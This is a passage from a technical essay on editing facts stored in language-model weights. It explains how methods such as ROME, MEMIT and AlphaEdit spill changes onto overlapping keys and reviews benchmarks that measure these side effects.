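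The tails are more informative, because an overlap of 0.3 would be about 19 standard deviations from zero for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Pairs that overlap this much must have something in common. A random sample of 128 subjects probably contains few that are closely related to any given one. Someone editing a fact about a footballer would have to consider thousands of other footballers, some of whom may have much more similar keys.

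### Mayakovsky and Bukovsky

One of the largest overlaps is between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. In the first layer (layer 0) of GPT-2 Small, an edit to Mayakovsky would pass 98% of its change on to Bukovsky, and an edit to Bukovsky would pass 87% on to Mayakovsky. These shares correspond to an angle of about 23 degrees between the whitened keys. The shares are 94% to 97% in the medium and large versions of GPT-2, and 100% in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues therefore expect that an edit at this layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. They think such overlaps occur because the facts are closely related, as both men were native speakers of Russian.

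A shared final token is a better explanation, since both names end in "ovsky" and the key comes from the last token of the name. The equations in the MEMIT paper show that GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, whereas most transformers apply attention first. GPT-J's first MLP therefore receives only the token itself, so any two subjects with the same last token have identical keys in that layer and an overlap of exactly 1.

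The other pairs with an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J also have matching endings. They include the French names Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, the Russian names Ulyanov and Nekrasov, and the operating systems Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. The next highest overlap is only 0.13, between Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, a sports car. Windows 95 and Windows 2000 are much more closely related but aren't among the top 20 pairs.

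In the GPT-2 models, attention comes first and can bring a little of the earlier part of the name into the key, which would explain why the overlap between Mayakovsky and Bukovsky is slightly below 1 there. The explanation is an inference, because Hu and colleagues don't report how each model divides the names into tokens, but it accounts for both the matches at exactly 1.00 and the sudden drop after them.

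If this is right, the pair is weak evidence about ordinary edits. ROME and MEMIT change later layers, where attention has been able to combine the parts of a name. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky may be much easier to tell apart there. The individual pairs that Hu and colleagues list are all from layer 0.

Other evidence suggests that the keys of subjects overlap more than those of ordinary words. The 2025 workshop paper *How Linearly Associative are Memories in Large Language Models?* compares the angles between keys in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. The angles between keys of randomly selected tokens were relatively close to 90 degrees, while those between keys of subject tokens in factual recall were significantly further from 90 degrees. The keys were unwhitened activation vectors, so whitening might remove part of the difference. But ROME estimates C from general Wikipedia text, in which most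 tokens aren't the last token of a subject's name. It therefore minimizes the disturbance across all kinds of words, and facts about other subjects may well be disturbed by more than the average of 0.016.

Two keys can also overlap very little even when they represent the same thing. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used p to measure how much of an English edit in Llama 3.1 8B reaches the same fact in another language. p peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 for German, but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. An English edit can therefore have almost no effect when the question is in Hindi.

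### From a shifted value to a wrong answer

The interference formula is exact for the edited matrix, because that matrix only multiplies its key. It predicts the model's answers less reliably, because later layers process the shifted value nonlinearly. The table for the Eiffel Tower is based on the assumption that these layers pass the shift on in proportion, which is more plausible for small shifts than for large ones.

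The direction of δ also matters, most clearly when a model stores several facts about one subject. The 128 facts include two about the University of Washington, that it "is based in" Seattle and that it "is located in" Seattle. Their overlap at layer 0 is 1.00 in all four models for which Hu and colleagues list pairs, because the key represents only the subject. Editing the Eiffel Tower's city therefore adds all of δ to the value that also supplies its height and builder. Those answers stay the same only if the later layers don't respond to the direction of δ when the question is about height or the builder. The overlap p is 1 for every fact about the edited subject, so it can't predict which of them will change.

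Direction was also the main obstacle in the multilingual study. Verma and colleagues calculated the change that each language's value would need and found that much of it was at right angles to the English change, so even a p of 1 would not have made the English edit work fully in the other languages.

An editor may also change a layer that doesn't store the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce, then edited each fact with ROME at nine layers. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the usual editing range of 4 to 9. Yet at every layer tested except the last, the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

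Facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to change there, as they should have been if tracing identified the best place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried several editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. Tracing has been more useful for choosing the token, since ROME works best on average at the last token of the subject.

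Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They tested only GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, on short English prompts. But their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ROME finds the single place where a fact is stored and rewrites it there.

The interference formula doesn't rely on that idea. It needs a key, a matrix and the desired change, and it holds even if the matrix contributed nothing to the old answer. But the result does undermine any attempt to use the load on one layer to predict the damage. A neighbouring fact may get its margin from several layers, so it could remain secure even if the edited layer is crowded. On the other hand, if several other layers still favour Paris, δ has to be large enough to outweigh all of them, and a larger δ also shifts the other keys further.

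### Neurons with a single job

Hu and colleagues attribute the overlaps to superposition. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the individual neurons of a language model, the middle units of its MLPs, are much easier to understand than superposition had led people to expect. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive and one for negative activations. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation for neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts, but calls the essay a working hypothesis.

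Other results support part of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a model's activity into recognisable concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that, in the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once to a model's output about 1% of the time or less.

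*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, its column of W. The entries of a key are therefore the activations of the layer's neurons. Even if each neuron has a single job, so that each entry has a clear meaning, two keys overlap and aren't orthogonal when they use the same neurons. For example, Mayakovsky and Bukovsky might both activate one neuron for Russian names and another for writers. An edit along Mayakovsky's key would change what those neurons contribute, so it would also change Bukovsky's value.

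Keys can overlap considerably even when few neurons are active. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. This left 320 active neurons per token in each layer, out of the 4,096 that the model selects. Suppose that a layer had 4,096 neurons and every key used 320 of them, all equally active. At most 12 subjects could then have keys with no neurons in common. Two keys with randomly chosen neurons would share about 25, an overlap of 0.08 before whitening. If the keys for two related subjects shared 96 neurons, their overlap would be 0.3.

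Other models need a larger share of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, although the number of neurons per token grew about twentyfold. Under the same simple assumptions, the expected overlap between two random keys equals this share, so it would be 0.38 in the smallest model and 0.22 in the largest. Whitening would remove much of this shared activity, but not the limit on exact preservation, which depends on the number of dimensions and not on whether they are interpretable.

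If Cammarata is right, keys overlap mainly because their subjects have something in common, so most of an edit's larger side effects should fall on related facts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

But even a neuron with a clear function can connect facts that have little to do with each other. Shone and Dunlap describe one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Changing this neuron's column of W to rename the tool would also lower the score of the right answer for the Gospel.

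## Measured side effects of editing

The interference formula predicts how far an edit shifts the value of another key, but researchers have to measure whether the model then answers differently. Cohen and colleagues built the first broad test, RippleEdits, in 2023.

### RippleEdits

Half of the edits in RippleEdits are true facts that volunteers had recently added to Wikidata, so the models probably hadn't learned them. The others are false and replace a correct answer with another of the same type, such as London instead of Paris as the capital of France. (The paper gives the total as 5,000 edits, but its three subsets add up to 4,000.) Each edit comes with 19 to 27 questions on average, all about facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object in Wikidata's network of facts.

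The questions belong to six kinds. The examples below are for an edit that gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | Question | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
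| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to make the edits. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the subset. The models scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but the other tests were much harder. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on both kinds of composition.

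ROME also scored only 37.6% on relation specificity, where the model has to keep its old answer. Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so ROME made about 62% of these answers wrong. That is close to the 64.7% that Huang and colleagues later found in GPT-J. The result also fits the interference formula, in which all facts about one subject share a key and so receive the edit's full change.

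Edits to facts about popular subjects produced fewer of the other changes that should follow from them. After ROME edits to GPT-J, logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. A popular subject appears in about 115 Wikidata triples on average and a random one in about 13, so more related facts have to change after an edit to a popular subject.

Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failed answers that Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave after ROME edits. In 20.5% of them the model gave the old answer, so the edit had not spread. In 45% it avoided answering, with words like "unknown", and in 34.5% it gave a wrong or unrelated answer. The sample mixes all kinds of question, including relation specificity questions, for which the old answer would have been correct and so could not be among the failures. Old answers therefore probably made up a larger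 share of the failures on questions whose answers needed to change.

Supplying the fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights. Cohen and colleagues put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question. The average score was 29 points higher than ROME's for LLaMA and more than 10 points higher for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. For popular subjects in LLaMA, relation specificity was 78.0% with the prompt and 20.6% with ROME. A prompt can still confuse the model about related facts, but it can't change any answer once it is removed. However, someone has to supply the fact every time it matters.

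These comparisons are less exact than they look, because RippleEdits scores only the edits that succeeded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the test with 100 edits to popular subjects, partly on models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Between 18 and 99 of them succeeded, depending on the model and method, so each score came from a different set of edits. A method that succeeds only on easy edits can look better than one that also succeeds on hard ones.

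Newer work still reports the problem. *EchoEdit*, by Shi, Huang and colleagues, describes existing methods as generally struggling when a question combines several facts. RippleEdits doesn't check facts far from the edit, such as whether changing the capital of France alters the model's answer about the population of Poland. *RippleBench*, by Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, presents a tool that generates questions from Wikipedia to measure these more distant effects. In one of its examples, a model loses some of its knowledge of allergies when someone removes its knowledge of virology.

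### Predicting which facts will move

Testing every fact after every edit would be very expensive, so it would help to know in advance which facts are at risk. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a score called GradSim, short for gradient similarity. The gradient gᵢ of fact i lists how much the log-probability of its answer would rise for a small increase in each of the model's weights. GradSim is the cosine of the angle between two facts' gradients:

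GradSim(i, j) = gᵢ·gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖‖gⱼ‖)

If a small training step moves the weights by εgᵢ to strengthen fact i, the log-probability of fact j's answer changes by about ε(gᵢ·gⱼ). When gᵢ·gⱼ is positive, strengthening either fact therefore also strengthens the other.

For a single MLP matrix, GradSim is closely related to crosstalk. If only one key per fact matters, the gradient is an outer product uᵢkᵢᵀ, where uᵢ is the direction in which the layer's output would have to move to make the answer more likely. The cosine of two outer products is the product of two cosines:

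cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) = cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) cos(kᵢ, kⱼ)

The first factor measures whether the two answers need the same change to the output, and the second is the overlap of the keys, without whitening. The share p in the interference formula leaves out the first factor. Two facts about one person have the same key, but their gradients can still be at right angles.

Qin and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.85 between GradSim and an edit's success at changing the facts that should follow from it. They found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same. GradSim therefore seems useful for predicting wanted changes, but much less useful for finding damage.

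Baser and colleagues concentrated on the damage. Their score, CLaRE, is also a cosine, but it compares two facts' hidden states, the vectors that a layer passes on to the next:

CLaRE(i, j) = hᵢ·hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖‖hⱼ‖)

CLaRE takes the vector h at the last token of the subject's name, in the last of the layers that causal tracing associates with facts. This is layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. CLaRE needs no gradients, so it is about 2.7 times as fast as GradSim. For Llama 3 8B, it also stores only 16 kilobytes per fact, compared with 32 gigabytes for a full gradient. That makes it practical to compare all 65 million pairs in the paper's collection of 11,427 facts, which covers 6,140 subjects.

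To test the score, Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs of facts each for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They edited one fact in each pair using five methods (ROME, MEMIT, PRUNE, RECT and AlphaEdit) and kept the other as a control. They measured the effect on the control fact by the absolute change in the log-probability of its original answer and by the logit shift, which is the distance between the model's scores for all possible next tokens before and after the edit.

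They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if pairs with higher similarity always have larger shifts. Across all models, methods and measures, the correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92 for CLaRE and from 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

The pairs were chosen to cover a wide range of logit shifts, as measured in a trial with AlphaEdit, which probably raises these figures. Most pairs of facts have a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, and edits had hardly any effect on control facts with a similarity below about 0.7. In a random sample, the correlation would therefore depend mostly on how pairs with tiny shifts are ranked, and it would probably be lower. A separate analysis in the same paper also gives lower correlations with the logit shift for Llama 3 (0.62 to 0.71 instead of 0.80 to 0.88), although it appears to use the same pairs and layer.

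A large logit shift doesn't necessarily make the model's answer wrong. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Even if the correct answer becomes less probable, the model can still choose it if its margin over the alternatives was large enough, and neither CLaRE nor GradSim takes that margin into account.

CLaRE is most useful as a list of facts to check. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a citizen of the UK has a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts in the collection. This figure is based on similar hidden states, not measured changes, although Baser and colleagues describe the Winslet fact as affecting the others. Some of the similarity may come from wording. In the prompt "The name of the country of citizenship of Kate Winslet is", the relation comes before the name, so the vector at the end of the name can carry information about both.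 The collection uses only 212 prompt formats, so sharing a format may partly explain why some facts look alike.

High similarity also doesn't guarantee a large effect. When Baser and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make London the capital of Denmark, the log-probability of Stockholm as the capital of Sweden changed by only 0.07, despite a similarity of 0.88. When they edited Llama 3 to make English the official language of Germany, the log-probability of Polish for Poland changed by 1.43. They count both effects as minimal, but if the logarithm is natural, the second is a change in probability by a factor of about four.

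Baser and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Two facts about similar things could have similar hidden states, but an edit could affect both for some other reason related to their subject matter. A stronger test would change how similar the two facts' hidden states are, keep everything else the same, and then repeat the edit.

Ordinary training on new text also changes unrelated answers. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* used 1,320 short texts to measure this effect, which it calls priming. In PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, the probability of a text's key words before training predicted how strongly those words would later appear where they didn't belong. The experiments didn't involve targeted edits, but the interference formula suggests that edits behave similarly, because a new answer that was less likely before the edit needs a larger change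 δ, which shifts other facts further.

### Edits that break a learned pattern

Pairwise scores measure an edit's side effect on each fact separately. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied what happens when the facts form a pattern. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged all of them in a circle three times, each time in a different random order. For each circle, eight relations connect every entity to its neighbours up to four places away in either direction, which makes 49,152 facts in total. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks along these connections.

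The transformer learned how the facts were related as well as the facts themselves. It recalled 94% to 99% of the facts it had seen, depending on the circle, and did equally well on facts it could only infer by reversing others. When Nishi and colleagues projected its internal vectors into a few dimensions, the entities lay on a ring in the right order.

They then used ROME to give one entity a false neighbour. When the false neighbour was one place away from the true one, the transformer's recall of other facts fell by less than 2 percentage points on average. When it was two places away, recall fell by about 67 points, and when it was four away, by 75 to 78. Even edits that corrected one of the model's mistakes lowered recall by about 22 points. MEMIT and newer methods did less harm, but still caused heavy losses when the false neighbour was further away.

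The rings were also badly distorted. To measure this, Nishi and colleagues listed the distances between all pairs of entity vectors in a matrix, D before the edit and D′ after it, and calculated

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Among the corrective edits, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. They call the distortion representation shattering and propose it as the reason that edits damage a model's wider abilities.

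Crosstalk alone may explain much of this. A false neighbour further round the ring probably needs a larger change δ, and a larger δ shifts every overlapping key further. If those keys belong to entities on a ring, the ring bends. Shattering would then be the effect of crosstalk in a model whose facts form a regular pattern, rather than a separate cause of damage. Nishi and colleagues argue that varying the edit distance comes close to an experiment on the geometry itself, but they don't claim to have proved that the distortion causes the errors.

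The small transformer also uses unusually short vectors, so its keys should overlap more, and a single edit should do far more damage than in a large language model. Its token vectors have only 24 entries, so its keys have 96 if its MLP is four times as wide, as is typical. By the calculation in the previous section, a typical overlap would then be 1/√96, or about 0.10, compared with 0.016 for keys with 4,096 entries.

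The tests on pretrained models are consistent with this. Llama 3 8B Instruct represents the months of the year as a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to give it 36 false statements about the calendar, each with an answer one month too early, such as that the month eight months after January is August. In further runs, the answers were two or three months too early. As the error grew, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, gradually fell. Since every run made 36 edits, the number of edits can't explain the difference. The months also became more distorted in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

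For facts not arranged in a ring, distance had little effect on distortion. Nishi and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place each of 25 European cities in another country. Moving a city to the country furthest away in the model's internal space caused about 15% more distortion than moving it to the nearest one. In the small transformer, an edit that moved a fact two places around the ring had caused about twelve times as much distortion as an edit that moved it one place.

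### The same fact in another language

An edit to a fact should also hold when someone asks about it in another language. Verma and colleagues edited facts in English in Llama 3.1 8B and then asked about them in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more likely than the old one. On CounterFact, the results were:

| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
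|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.0% | 89.6% | 58.7% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| ROME | 50.8% | 72.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.6% |

AlphaEdit's results match the key overlaps fairly well, since English keys overlap far more with German keys than with Hindi or Urdu keys. ROME's results are harder to explain, because its edits were made in English but did better in German.

The figures for Hindi and Urdu may overstate the transfer. A model that hasn't learned a fact in Hindi might rank the new answer above the old one about half the time even without an edit, so a success rate of 58.7% could include very little real transfer. Measuring how often the unedited model ranks the new answer higher would show how much of that rate comes from the edit.

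When MEMIT makes many edits at once, the change that reaches a question in Hindi or Urdu mixes the right edit with all the others in the batch. Verma and colleagues found that the other edits' contribution was 8 to 20 times as large as the right edit's, compared with 4 to 5 times for German. They also trained the model to give translated facts more similar representations, which increased the key overlap substantially but only partly improved the transfer of edits, and made the model somewhat worse at other tasks.

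Poor transfer between languages and damage to unrelated facts both depend on the overlap between keys, but the first involves too little overlap and the second too much. The keys for the Eiffel Tower in English and Hindi should be close together because they stand for the same thing, while the keys for Mayakovsky and Bukovsky should be far apart. An editing method can't tell from the size of the overlap whether two keys stand for the same thing.

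### Many edits in a row

Models can deteriorate badly after repeated editing. Nishi and colleagues made 36 edits in a row because earlier studies had detected harm in large models most consistently after many successive edits. Gu and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, found that editing also harms a model's general abilities, such as reasoning.

The interference formula predicts a gradual decline. In the Eiffel Tower example, a typical edit shifts the balance between two answers by 0.16, and a fact has a margin of 4. If the shifts are random and independent, one particular competing answer will have overtaken the correct one for about 0.6% of facts with this margin after 100 edits, 16% after 650 and 29% after 2,000. Facts with small margins fail first. The calculation doesn't predict that the rest will fail suddenly, as they do in a Hopfield network, where errors feed back into the same weights.

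However, Yang and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both reported in 2024 that even a single edit can make a model collapse, leaving it unable to do other tasks. Typical crosstalk is much too weak to cause this, but an edit to an unusual key could do far more damage. The edited key's typical overlap with other keys is 1 divided by its length after whitening, and that length is usually about 64. If the length were only 4, the overlap would be 0.25, and an edit that shifts its own fact by 10 would typically shift others by 2.5, up or down. If these shifts followed a bell curve, about a fifth of the facts with a margin of 4 would lose more than half of it, and about 5% would lose all of it.

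Long series of edits also break the assumptions behind the simple calculation. ROME estimates the overlaps between keys from the unedited model. When a method edits several layers, each change to an early layer alters the keys of the later ones, so the old estimate gradually becomes less accurate. The weights can also grow until the layer's output is unlike anything the later layers received in training. Those layers could respond in ways that adding up small shifts would not predict.

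### Wanted and unwanted changes

Reducing the overlap between keys would protect unrelated facts, but it could also prevent some of the changes that should follow from an edit. Huang and colleagues looked for this conflict in GPT-J by grouping edits by how close the keys of neighbouring facts were to the edited key. Facts that should have stayed the same tended to be damaged more when their keys were closer. Facts that should have changed tended to update more successfully when their keys were moderately close, but sometimes less successfully when the keys were very close, particularly if the facts needed different new answers.

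Other features of the neighbourhood were linked mainly to either damage or wanted changes. Where the facts to be preserved were crowded together, edits did more damage but didn't produce many more of the wanted changes. Where pretraining had made related facts tend to change together, edits produced more of the wanted changes, and the link with damage was weaker. Huang and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations because they measured existing neighbourhoods and didn't create them.

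AlphaEdit changed more of the facts that should have changed than ROME did (66.8% against 60.5%), but it also spoiled more of the facts that should have stayed the same (71.2% against 65.9%). GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan its edits, did best on both measures, changing 68.2% of the first group and spoiling 54.5% of the second. A method can therefore improve on one measure without getting worse on the other, at least when it uses information about how the facts are related.

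The overlap between keys doesn't show which related facts should change after an edit. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi to a club in another country, his league and country of residence should probably change, but his birthplace shouldn't. All these facts share his key and receive the same δ, which ROME computes mainly to produce the new club's name.

Other consequences involve keys that may barely overlap with the edited one. After the edit gives Prince a sibling, a question about the sibling of Paisley Park Records' founder requires the model to look up the founder and then the founder's sibling. The edit can help only if the second lookup happens in a layer that contains it, so a model that identifies Prince after that layer may never use the new value. A question about Carminowe's sibling starts from Carminowe's key instead, and a fact stored in one direction isn't automatically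 stored in the other.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* attributes every kind of ripple effect to correlations in the model's internal space. This explains missing consequences poorly, because an edit can fail to update a fact that follows from it when the two facts' keys don't overlap at all.

The capacity theory of random patterns treats every stored pair as independent of the others, so it does not account for the effects an edit should have on related facts. Under this theory, an ideal edit changes one answer and leaves the rest the same, even where RippleEdits would count an unchanged answer as an error.

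Logic doesn't always determine what else should change after an edit. Nishi and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes Reggie Miller, instead of Michael Jordan, the most valuable player of the 1998 basketball season. The edited model's output might then imply that Jordan's team never reached the finals that year, that Miller played for that team, or neither. The new fact fits more than one consistent set of facts, and the edit doesn't specify which one the model should describe.

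## Editing methods that reduce interference, and their costs

A ROME edit adds part of its change to the value of every key that overlaps with the edited one. Newer methods steer the change into directions that other keys hardly use, make the changes for different facts less alike, or store new facts outside the shared weights.

### Writing in directions that other keys hardly use

AlphaEdit, a method from 2024, restricts a MEMIT-style update to directions in which sampled keys have small components. It computes C, the average of kkᵀ over keys k from a large sample of Wikipedia text. Each eigenvector of C is a direction in key space, and its eigenvalue is the average squared component of the sampled keys in that direction. AlphaEdit builds a matrix U whose columns are the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a small threshold τ, forms the projection P = UUᵀ, and allows only weight changes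 of the form ΔWP. A key at right angles to all the columns of U has Pk = 0, so its value stays the same.

For a single edit, the smallest change of this form and the share that reaches another key are

ΔW = δ(Pkₑ)ᵀ / ‖Pkₑ‖²,  p(kₑ, kⱼ) = (Pkₑ)·(Pkⱼ) / ‖Pkₑ‖²

The root-mean-square share over the sampled keys is at most √τ/‖Pkₑ‖. With τ = 0.02, a common setting for Llama 3, this bound is about 0.14 divided by the length of the projected key.

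Like AlphaEdit, the projection rule for Hopfield networks attaches each value to a vector at right angles to the other keys. Both methods are sensitive to small changes in a key when its projection onto that vector is short. If a key of length 1 has a projection of length 0.2, a reworded prompt that shifts the key by 0.1 along that projection strengthens or weakens the edit by half.

For the same edit, AlphaEdit can't disturb the layer's outputs less than ROME does on average over the sampled keys, because ROME's formula already minimizes that average. AlphaEdit's advantage in long series of edits probably comes partly from other differences, such as spreading each edit over five layers and penalizing large changes to the weights.

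The number of directions left for editing depends on the threshold τ. The eigenvalues of C add up to the average squared length of a key. If that average were 50, at most 50/0.02 = 2,500 directions could have eigenvalues above a threshold of 0.02. Keys in Llama 3.1 8B have 14,336 entries, so at least 11,836 directions would remain. A higher threshold leaves more directions for editing but lets edits disturb the sampled keys more. A threshold of zero would leave none if the sampled keys span the space.

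Edits can interfere with each other when the preserved keys leave too few free directions. Suppose that keys have three dimensions and the preserved keys all lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, so that edits can use only the third. An edit to the key (0.6, 0, 0.8) succeeds fully and doesn't affect the preserved keys. But the key (0, 0.8, 0.6) receives 75% of the same change, and a later edit to that key also alters the first edit, because any change in the only free direction affects both facts.

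In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) tested AlphaEdit on long series of edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. They measured locality, the share of tokens that stay the same in answers to unrelated questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, locality fell from 0.88 after 100 edits to 0.74 after 1,000, 0.65 after 2,000 and 0.03 after 5,000. In a 32-billion-parameter model whose keys have 25,600 entries, it was 0.95 after 1,000 edits. Wider keys leave more room for edits, which may explain the difference, but the two models also differ in other ways.

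Fang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fixed projection, which protects the Wikipedia sample but not the directions that later edits add. That could explain why the model forgets earlier edits, but less well why nearly all unrelated answers change between 2,000 and 5,000 edits. Those answers may change because the weights grow too large. In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) measured this growth for older methods in Llama 2 7B. After 100 ROME edits, the norm of the edited layer's weights had risen from 117 to 269. With MEMIT, it was only 122 after 100 edits but 6,307 after 500, by which point the edits were far larger than the weights learned in training.

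AlphaEdit also seems to have no fixed number of edits at which it fails. Li and Chu used it to make 5,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 69% to 65%.

### Making the changes less alike

When MEMIT makes many edits at once, it solves

ΔW(C + Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ) = Σᵢ rᵢkᵢᵀ

where rᵢ is the difference between the value that edit i needs and the value the layer now returns. (MEMIT scales C to set how strongly it protects old facts.) Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *NAMET*, show that the error for one edit grows when its outer products resemble those of other edits, which they call embedding collision. As with GradSim, the resemblance is the product of two cosines, one for the r vectors and one for the keys. The model determines the keys, so an editor can separate the edits only by changing the r vectors.

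NAMET makes the r vectors point in more varied directions by changing one line of MEMIT's code. MEMIT searches for each new value using several versions of the prompt, most of which begin with random text. The version without random text is shorter, so the software adds meaningless padding tokens to the end. NAMET moves this padding to the beginning, where it acts as noise.

Dai and colleagues made 10,000 edits at once and counted an edit as successful only if the new object was the model's top answer. In Llama 2 7B, NAMET raised the success rate from 25% to 89%. In Llama 3 8B, where MEMIT already reached 93.8%, the gain was 0.1 points. Success on reworded prompts was much lower, at 61% and 66%. AlphaEdit, which was designed for sequential edits, reached 83% in Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.5% in Llama 2 7B.

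There is moderate evidence that collisions cause the failures. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 7B, 95% of the failed edits ranked in the top half on at least one of three collision measures, but 87.5% of all edits would do so by chance if the measures were independent. Comparing the extremes is more convincing. With five tokens of other text before the prompt, the ten edits with the most similar outer products succeeded 47% of the time, while the ten with the least similar outer products succeeded 83% of the time.

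AdaEdit makes two changes to MEMIT. It computes the new values from the MLP's output alone, because Li and Chu found that vectors computed this way were less similar to one another than those computed from the full hidden state. It also makes each update sparser before adding it to the weights. To do this, it splits the update into outer products by singular value decomposition and keeps the largest ones. It then sets all but the largest entries of their vectors to zero, rescales the vectors to their original length, and multiplies them to form the new update. The idea of sparsifying updates came from an experiment in which discarding 80% of an update's entries did not harm the edits.

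This resembles using sparse patterns in Hopfield networks, but it wouldn't reduce crosstalk with a random, dense key, because the rescaling restores the vector's length. It should help mainly if the largest entries belong to neurons that few other facts use.

After 3,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, AdaEdit and AlphaEdit succeeded on 97.3% and 97.2% of CounterFact edits, respectively, and both succeeded on about 91% of reworded prompts. Specificity, the score for neighbouring facts, fell from 88.7% before editing to about 68% with both methods and to 14.1% with MEMIT. Although AdaEdit and AlphaEdit are quite different, both prevented a collapse and left a similar amount of damage to neighbouring facts.

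### Several edits to one subject

This kind of separation does not help when two edits have the same key. Suppose a batch changes both the Eiffel Tower's city and its builder. The key represents only the subject, so MEMIT's matrix would have to map the same vector to two different values. The least-squares solution maps it to roughly their average, which may produce neither answer. MEMIT-Merge avoids the conflict by computing a single value for each subject that is meant to produce all the new answers about it.

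The problem is common when an editor also adds the facts that follow from an edit. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) use logical rules to add these facts in *ChainEdit*. They searched Wikidata for chains of relations that often connect the same two entities as a single relation. For example, following a person's birthplace to its country often gives the person's nationality. The search produced 3,120 candidate rules, and they then used the language model to judge which ones hold generally.

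If an edit makes Carol's husband the father of Alice, a rule can imply that Carol is now Alice's mother. ChainEdit asks the model for the father's spouse, turns the answer into a new triple and adds it to the batch of edits. Both edits then have Alice as their subject.

On RippleEdits, ChainEdit raised MEMIT's score for logical generalisation in Llama 3 8B from 18.6% to 58.7%. But the success rate of the original edit fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, which Dong and colleagues attribute to conflicts between edits to the same subject. With MEMIT-Merge, logical generalisation rose to 61.5% and the original edit succeeded 98.2% of the time.

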